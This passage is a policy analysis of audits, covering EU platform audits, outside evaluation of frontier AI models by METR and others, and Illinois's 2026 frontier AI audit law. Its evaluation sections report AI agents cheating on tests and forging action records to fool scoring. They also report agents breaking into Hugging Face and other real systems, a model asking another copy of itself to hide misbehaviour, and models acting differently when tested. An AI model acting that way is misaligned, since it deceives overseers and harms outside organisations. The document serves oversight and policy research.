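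It is harder to tell how much the opinions mean. Zornetta (2026), in what appears to be the first academic study of the audits, examined the reports on 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' claims about transparency. One difficulty is that much of the Act is general. It requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but doesn't say how much risk may remain. In the first round, some of the benchmarks for judging compliance came from the platforms themselves. In those cases, the opinion shows only whether the platform met its own target, which may have been easy to meet. DSA Observatory still thinks publishing these benchmarks is useful, because outsiders can now argue that a particular one is too low.

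The clearest sign of pressure on auditors comes from X, formerly Twitter. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other platforms' auditors and gave unfavourable findings on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The theory of hired auditors predicts this, though X could have had other reasons, and a new auditor isn't necessarily more lenient. The Act's independence rules don't stop a platform from dropping an auditor after a bad report, and other auditors will have noticed that X replaced FTI after one, whatever its reasons.

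### How the Commission has used the audits

According to Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025), the Commission and national regulators spent a year searching the platforms' risk assessments and audits for the most common dangers. In November 2025 the board of national regulators, working with the Commission, published a list of these dangers and of measures that reduce them. The dangers listed include child sexual abuse material and the sale of dangerous products, according to the Polish regulator UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025).

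There is less evidence that the audits lead to enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for a misleading verification badge, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. But it opened the investigation in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit, so X's audit can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have provided support for the case later. DSA Observatory doubts how seriously the Commission takes the audits when enforcing the rules on systemic risk. The campaign group Liberties compared the platforms' own risk reports from the two rounds and found no meaningful change in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate. One year is a short time for a large company to change its practices, but the platforms don't seem to have faced much pressure on this subject from either the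 audits or the regulators.

The Commission can demand documents and inspect offices itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the auditors to catch everything. It can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $30 million, or 30 times the maximum first fine under the American frontier laws. As in Gujarat, a bad finding is more likely to change a company's behaviour when a severe penalty may follow.

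### What would carry over to frontier AI

The two laws produced very different numbers of audits. The EU's first round yielded reports from all 19 designated services, while students in New York found reports for 18 of 391 employers. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. That number is unknown because New York lets employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. In the EU, the Commission names the companies that must have an audit, based on user numbers that it can question.

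The frontier laws are closer to the European approach, since they define a large developer by computing operations and revenue. But developers count their own computing operations, and they are the first to judge whether a new version of a model is "substantially modified" and so needs a new transparency report. A state could publish a list of the developers it considers covered and require any company near the threshold to explain in a signed statement why it is exempt. A company that stayed silent would then be breaking a rule, and a false explanation would give the state a specific claim to disprove.

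Clear criteria are harder to write. New York City's test is precise but narrow. The EU's audits cover broader questions, but platforms help decide what counts as a good result. An audit of a claim about biological weapons could fail in either way, if the auditor ran a fixed list of questions and published a score that nobody had to act on, or confirmed that the developer met a standard in its own framework. Because the frontier laws let developers set their own thresholds, a state would have to define at least some results that count as a failure regardless of the developer's framework.

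Even a good audit achieves little if the agency can't tell it from a bad one. New York City's officials read 32 published audits and missed most of what the Comptroller's staff noticed. A state agency that oversees frontier developers would need technical staff and someone to check its reading of the reports. The Comptroller provided that check for New York City, but published the results almost two and a half years after the law took effect.

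## What outside evaluators can verify about frontier models

Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start until 2028, so most of the evidence about checking frontier developers comes from voluntary work. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has done much of it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without any company's involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, so unlike a hired auditor, it has no fee to lose. Developers do give it access to their models and free credits to run them, and they can refuse that access.

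### Measuring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risks.

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it from over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other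 public model it had tested with the same software, and the model's time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None published |

The estimates differ so much partly because they rely on a small number of long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of those tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

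METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, because its own test hadn't settled the question. METR therefore supported the claim that the model was below the threshold without independently confirming it.

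OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the post. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Hugging Face investigation

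In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark on AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned during six days at OpenAI.

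OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators noted the limits of this selection, OpenAI added a broader set, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. To check whether the set of transcripts was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. TÜV's auditors could have exposed the breast implant fraud with a similar cross-check.

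The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the benchmark's automatic scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of an agent's actions, apparently from small trials of a method for fooling the scoring system. An auditor who relies on a developer's logs may therefore need to check whether the models have tampered with them.

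The investigation also had serious limits. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators need to be able to run every model involved in an incident and search the training data for similar behaviour, among other things. The three investigators at OpenAI couldn't run the main model, which the company had also blocked its own researchers from using. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

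OpenAI published its own account of the incident, which METR didn't see beforehand and had agreed not to assess. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes and whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's Attorney General called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's findings can't support or refute that number because looking for a wider pattern was outside the agreed scope.

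METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but the disclosure shows that an evaluator can feel pressure to please a developer even when it takes no payment.

### Risks from models used inside the company

State agencies get only developers' own summaries of the risks from using their models internally. METR, an outside evaluator, examined these risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and some non-public information, including how the companies used them. The *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability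 and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Anthropic has also let METR check its written risk assessments. For a review in 2025, it gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models, a draft review by its own staff and the evidence for an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 hadn't crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model acting against its developer's intentions was very low but not negligible. However, it found weaknesses in the reasoning. It also had less confidence in Anthropic's tests, because they had missed some minor misbehaviour and METR suspected there was more.

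METR came closest to correcting a developer in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold by that date.

METR published the review alongside the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. One of Anthropic's thresholds is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause.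 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it, as she writes in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The confidence interval includes values above and below 2, so the benchmark scores alone can't settle the disagreement.

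Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which makes it harder for other researchers to check METR's work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this but argued that publishing the details could help other companies speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator in confidence.

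### Four levels of assurance

These exercises differ in how much the evaluator had to take on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for describing this. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information, so testing a released product as an ordinary customer wouldn't qualify.

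The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
- theft of models or user data
- social harms, such as addiction

Auditors look at the whole company, because a dangerous model may never go on sale and a model's safety may depend on staff who are careless. They also choose their own measures instead of only confirming the results of tests the company selected.

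Outside evaluators get more access at higher levels of assurance. That access can include model internals, training records, the allocation of computing power, governance documents and staff interviews.

| AI Assurance Level (AAL) | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor examines | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides | Mainly a particular system, with the access that the best current assessments get | Yes; the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
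| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states | More non-public information, and risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Little enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same range, with evidence strong enough to expose deception | No |

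The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation looks like AAL-1, since it concerned one model and relied partly on OpenAI's own figures. METR's autumn work at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2. At both levels an auditor could still miss deception, so a state can't expect its verifiers to guarantee a developer's honesty. It would also need whistleblowers and its own power to demand documents.

Brundage and colleagues want researchers and companies to pilot the top two levels soon, so that the methods are ready when governments need them. They also suggest that the public could see a redacted audit report, while company boards and, in some cases, regulators receive the full one.

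### Why a good result can be wrong

Even with better access, evaluators could still reach wrong conclusions, for example because a model may recognise that it is being tested. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that earlier research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed that models may behave differently when this happens. This matters most for claims about behaviour, such as whether a model will refuse a dangerous request, but a model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

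METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that catches and discloses such incidents would probably catch worse ones. By the same reasoning, it could be a bad sign if a later model appeared to misbehave much less. That model might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection, and METR says a traditional pre-release test can't show which. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

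Testers may also fail to draw out an ability that a model has. Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a weapon 300 times and never gets a dangerous answer. A model that answers dangerously 1% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 300 attempts. The test therefore can't rule out a 1% failure rate, at which an attacker who tried 1,000 times would get about ten dangerous answers. An attacker with better methods than the tester's could get more.

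Benchmarks can fail too. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks in a benchmark, its score no longer shows how capable it is. METR's tasks had come close to this point with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 270 hours was well beyond the range METR trusts. In the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident, an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. This would make models look less capable than they are, and METR found that impossible tasks also led agents to look for ways to cheat.

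Finally, a correct result can go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, first tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It later found a substantial gap between the abilities of that version and the final one. However well the institute ran the first test, it could not have confirmed a claim about the finished model. A lack of independence did not cause this problem, since the institute has no clients to please. A state could require each audit report to identify the exact version tested, and the developer to say what it has changed since.

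### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what the evaluators should see or how they should report it.

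At the end of the month, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the accord is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish.

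Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it could also lose the joint business.

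METR followed on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, though Anthropic became more flexible during negotiations. It now plans three tiers of access:

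1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge publicly.
3. Evaluators also get employee-like access, with similar rights to publish. METR is in this tier.

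SecureBio's work comes closest to checking the invented claim about biological weapons, but SecureBio has the weakest right to publish. If it found such a claim to be false, Anthropic could stop it from telling the public. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's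 safeguards would detect this.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams have | Agreed claims, models and periods, with relevant code, data and training results |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Pre-approved staff only, unless OpenAI agrees; no internal messages on Slack |
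| Control over findings | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

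Critics argue that OpenAI's programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

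Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's earlier pledge. If so, a company can meet the accord while withholding much of what an employee would see. It is too early to judge what embedding achieves, because METR's November reports on Anthropic came from a separate project that began before the pledges, and Apollo has not yet published its two reports.

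These agreements give states no right to the findings, and states can't require developers to continue the agreements. California is considering on-site verifiers of its own, which could change both limits.

### When a test causes harm

The Hugging Face break-in began as a test. Tom's Guide reports that Claude models also escaped from cybersecurity tests that should have been sealed off from the internet and got into the real systems of outside organisations. METR is investigating. The UK AI Security Institute has also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. Even skilled testers can therefore expose outsiders to harm, and a law that requires more testing will increase that risk unless it also regulates how verifiers test.

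Before testing dangerous abilities, a verifier should confirm that the test environment is isolated, and someone who can stop the test should watch it throughout. The contract should settle who notifies the owner of an affected system, who pays for any damage and whose insurance covers it.

Verifiers also need good security, because a model without safeguards is useful for testing but a thief could use it for an attack. OpenAI reduced this danger by letting METR use GPT-5.6 Sol remotely instead of giving it a copy. A state that accredits verifiers could require containment and security as well as technical skill.

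The frontier laws don't require verifiers to report incidents. If a model broke into a company's computers during an audit without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the state might never receive a report of it. An accreditation rule could require verifiers to report any escape from a test immediately, whether or not it caused harm.

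## The Illinois audit by a firm the developer hires

METR and Apollo examine models under voluntary agreements, which states can't require developers to continue. From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Governor Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

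| Design question | Answer in the Illinois Act |
|---|---|
| Who admits the verifier? | Nobody, though the firm must have "demonstrated competence" |
| Who chooses it? | The developer |
| Who pays it? | The developer, but pay can't depend on the result |
| What may it see? | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, under the developer's security rules |
| Who receives its findings? | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions |
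| What legal effect do they have? | None automatically, but the Attorney General can sue over violations that the audit reveals |

### From hiring to publication

The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit and doesn't specify the period the audit must cover. A developer could apparently hire its first auditor late in 2028 and publish nothing until 2029.

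The auditor's signed report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the relevant part of the Act
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
- the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible and what authority they have
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the firm manages such conflicts
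- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed

The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. If each missed audit counted as one violation, skipping the first five would cost at most $13 million. A thorough audit of a frontier developer could cost more than that, so the penalty alone may not be enough to make a company commission one.

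However, a missing audit would be easy to notice. The agency must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone can check whether each one has posted an audit. New York City has no such list for its hiring law. A company that wrongly decided it was below the Illinois thresholds would be missing from the list, but it would risk a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing.

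### How the clause changed in May 2026

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a different bill, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Senator Mary Edly-Allen replaced its text with a frontier AI law through the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May. In committee two days later, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the draft's audit clause would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

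On 19 May, Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which contained the audit clause that became law. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 the following week.

| | Draft of 11 May | Enacted Act |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | No requirement | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with frontier safety experts |
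| Conflicts of interest | No rule beyond the word "independent" | No financial interest in either direction; no pay that depends on results |
| Problems the auditor must report | Any non-compliance it identifies | Material deviations |
| Limits on the auditor's access | None stated | The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, and require work on its premises |
| Deadline for publication | None | 30 days |
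| What the state may see on request | Everything except what federal law required the developer to redact | The report with the same kinds of redaction as the public version |

The second draft was better at keeping out auditors who were unqualified or had conflicts of interest, but it gave the state less information. The changes responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency management agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that supports AI regulation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The article doesn't show who asked for which change, so it would be unfair to assume that Anthropic wanted the state to see less.

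### No accreditation

Curran's neighbour would probably not qualify as an auditor under the enacted Act, but no official checks an auditor's qualifications before it starts work. The developer decides whether the firm it hires is qualified. If it hired an obviously unqualified firm, the Attorney General could later argue in court that no valid audit had taken place.

The competence rule is also fairly easy to meet. The Act's examples of competence concern whom the firm has hired rather than its past work. An accounting firm that hired a few safety researchers as contractors could argue that it had the necessary experience, even if it had never tested a frontier model.

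This flexibility may help with the supply of auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few firms will qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told lawmakers that both small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. Both views could be right, since a firm may meet the Act's test without being very good at the job. In the EU, strict admission rules left too few certifiers for medical devices. Illinois is less likely to run short because it has no admission process, but this also gives the state little assurance of quality.

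### The developer's choice of auditor

The ban on financial interests rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, or one that the developer partly owns. It doesn't cover the audit fee, which the Act expressly allows. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban also covers, for example, a consulting contract or a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture. The Act requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest among individual members of the audit team but doesn't forbid them.

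The Act doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report, as X did, for whatever reason, under the EU's Digital Services Act. The developer doesn't have to explain the change either. The ban on result-based pay doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor can receive the same fee for every result and still lose next year's contract. In the earlier illustrative calculation, that future income made leniency profitable. The Act leaves this incentive in place and adds no back-checks to catch a false pass. Its penalties apply only to developers, so only other laws or the risk to its reputation could deter a dishonest or careless auditor.

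Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one. A trial could help developers fix real problems early. It would also let them find out how strict an auditor is before choosing it, and they wouldn't have to publish the result.

Developers could still choose good auditors. The Act permits payment but doesn't require it, so a non-profit could do the audit for free, as METR does with its evaluations. Even then, the developer could choose a different auditor.

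### Standards that don't exist yet

Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The term "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies publish detailed standards for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting a conclusion. An AI auditor could borrow those general methods, but the standards don't specify how many attempts to draw out dangerous knowledge from a model are enough, or what counts as a good safety framework.

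The Act doesn't set a level of assurance, unlike the EU's rules for online platforms, so one firm might interview a few managers while another reconstructs every test from the logs, and both might describe the developer as substantially compliant. Readers would have to compare the methods sections to notice the difference.

"Internal controls" is another undefined term, as DLA Piper notes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins expect auditors to look for controls such as a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk, and set procedures for reporting serious incidents to senior staff. These are worth having, and an auditor can check them through documents and interviews, but a company could have all of them and still run weak tests.

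### What the auditor and the state can see

The auditor is entitled to all "materials" that it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. It isn't clear that these include the model itself, let alone a version with its safeguards removed. The law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that developers adapt the security procedures they already use for red-teaming and outside access to model weights, so it seems to think auditors may need more than documents. The Act doesn't appoint anyone to settle the dispute if a developer refuses access to a model, but the auditor could disclose that it lacked access when it describes the information it reviewed.

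If the security limits stop an auditor from copying or keeping evidence, it may be unable to show later why it reached its conclusion. The PCAOB relies on reading company auditors' working papers, and a similar inspection in Illinois might find very few. The Act exempts auditors' working papers from public-records law if they reach the state, but it doesn't give the state a right to demand them. Some security rules are justified, since an auditor's notes on how to defeat a model's safeguards would be dangerous if stolen. A compromise would be to let the auditor keep its papers in a secure room at the developer's offices, where state inspectors could read them.

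The state has weaker rights of access than the auditor. According to DLA Piper, no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. Developers can redact it on the same grounds as the other documents they publish. Officials can ask for access to the report, but developers can still redact it on those grounds, so asking seems to gain officials little.

State regulators could argue that they should see some of what a developer redacts from the public version of the audit report. The Act allows only "necessary" redactions, and it exempts any unredacted audit report held by the state from public-records requests. A developer may need to hide a trade secret from its rivals but not from an agency that can keep it confidential. But a developer could reply that legislators replaced a draft that gave much stronger access, and that history probably favours the developer.

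A developer may not redact a finding just because it is embarrassing, and must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can. The redaction rules are among the duties the auditor checks, so the next year's auditor could report an improper redaction. Until then, probably only the developer and the first auditor would have seen both the redacted and unredacted versions.

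The auditor has no duty to warn the state directly about a serious danger, and the developer may bind it to confidentiality. The whistleblower protections are written for employees, so it is unclear how far they would protect an outside firm that reported a danger. By contrast, the FDA's private device reviewers send the agency their full file, and auditors of imported food must immediately notify the agency of serious health risks.

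### Does the audit test whether a risk claim is true?

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much the audit covers. The law firm Cooley describes it as an audit of compliance with the whole Act, and expects AI audits to involve judgements about how safe a model is and whether its safeguards work. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a narrower check of whether the developer followed its own framework, which does not evaluate the model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate.

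The Act's wording doesn't exactly match either description. The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and redactions. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported its safety incidents.

But the section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, the auditor must therefore consider whether the developer broke that ban, which it can't do properly without asking whether the developer's risk claims are true. An auditor who took this view would have good grounds to ask for test results and perhaps the model.

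But the required contents of the report focus on compliance and internal controls, and don't mention testing a model or giving an opinion on any particular claim. Under the good-faith exception, an auditor could also review how the developer prepared the statement, decide that the process was reasonable, and never find out whether the model was dangerous.

I think the literal reading fits the text better, since an auditor who ignored the ban wouldn't have audited the whole section.

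 In practice the narrow reading may prevail, because developers choose their auditors and can hire firms that share it.

### The biological-weapons claim under the Act

Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2028 and publishes the claim "Our model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons." Its framework promises to test the model on 200 biology questions and have outside specialists review the answers. The audit doesn't have to happen before the release, so customers may have been using the model for months when the auditor arrives.

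If the developer skipped the specialist review, the audit should work well. The auditor would find that the specialists' report was missing and describe a material deviation. Even from a redacted version of that finding, the Attorney General would know where to look and might have the grounds for suspicion needed to demand more documents. The developer could then face a penalty for breaking its own framework.

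The audit is much less useful if the developer did everything it promised but the 200 questions were too easy. The auditor would find the test results, the specialists' report and a senior manager's approval, and could truthfully conclude that the developer had substantially complied, even though the model might still help someone make a weapon. The Act doesn't forbid the auditor to criticise the questions, but it only requires recommendations about compliance with the Act.

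A more ambitious auditor might ask to test the model without its safeguards. The developer could answer that this wasn't reasonably necessary for a compliance audit. If the auditor insisted and got a dangerous answer from the model, the developer could redact the details for public safety, which would be proper in the public version. The state might then learn that a problem existed without learning how serious it was.

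The Illinois audit can test a developer's claim of compliance fairly well, but it tests claims about capability and safeguards only if the auditor chooses to and the developer cooperates. The Act gives no safe harbour to a developer with a clean report, though the report could still support a good-faith defence.

### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, praised its "enforceable accountability" and hoped that other states and the federal government would build on it, CBS News reported. OpenAI argued mainly for matching state laws that would form a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Support from the companies facing the audit shows that they find it acceptable,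 which is weak evidence that it will be demanding.

TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress made similar arguments, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The Center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise and methods.

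The industry groups are right that the standards are missing, and a later start date won't by itself produce them, because the Act doesn't assign anyone to write them. But their objection is stronger against an audit of whether a model is safe than against one of whether a company kept its promises. An auditor needs little subjective judgement to check that a developer ran a test it had described in detail. Vague promises are harder to check. The Center cites a framework under which the developer "may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find that the developer had broken that promise.

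The audit could make this problem worse. Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practices, and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege in the process. A developer can reduce these gaps by improving its practices or by promising less. The Center therefore wants other states to set standards for what an adequate framework must contain, which would also answer part of TechNet's complaint.

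Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups and small AI companies, called the audit an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold largely resolves this problem, since a company that size can afford an auditor. Kudon argues, plausibly, that more companies will cross the threshold as the industry grows. He also objected that the audit broke with the plan for three states to follow the same framework in the first year. It did, but the rest of the Act closely matches the other two states' laws, so a developer mainly has to add one audit to work it is already doing.

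Some supporters worry that the law is too weak. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that transparency, testing and auditing should be the foundation of accountability rather than its upper limit. He sees a risk that modest requirements will become the long-term norm, according to CNHI.

### What the emergency management agency can do before 2028

The agency doesn't have to review the audit reports it receives, and the Act gives it no express power to make binding rules about audits. A separate Illinois House bill, *HB4705*, combined third-party audits of large developers with rulemaking by the Attorney General. The NYU Center suggests that the agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The agency doesn't appear to have done so since July.

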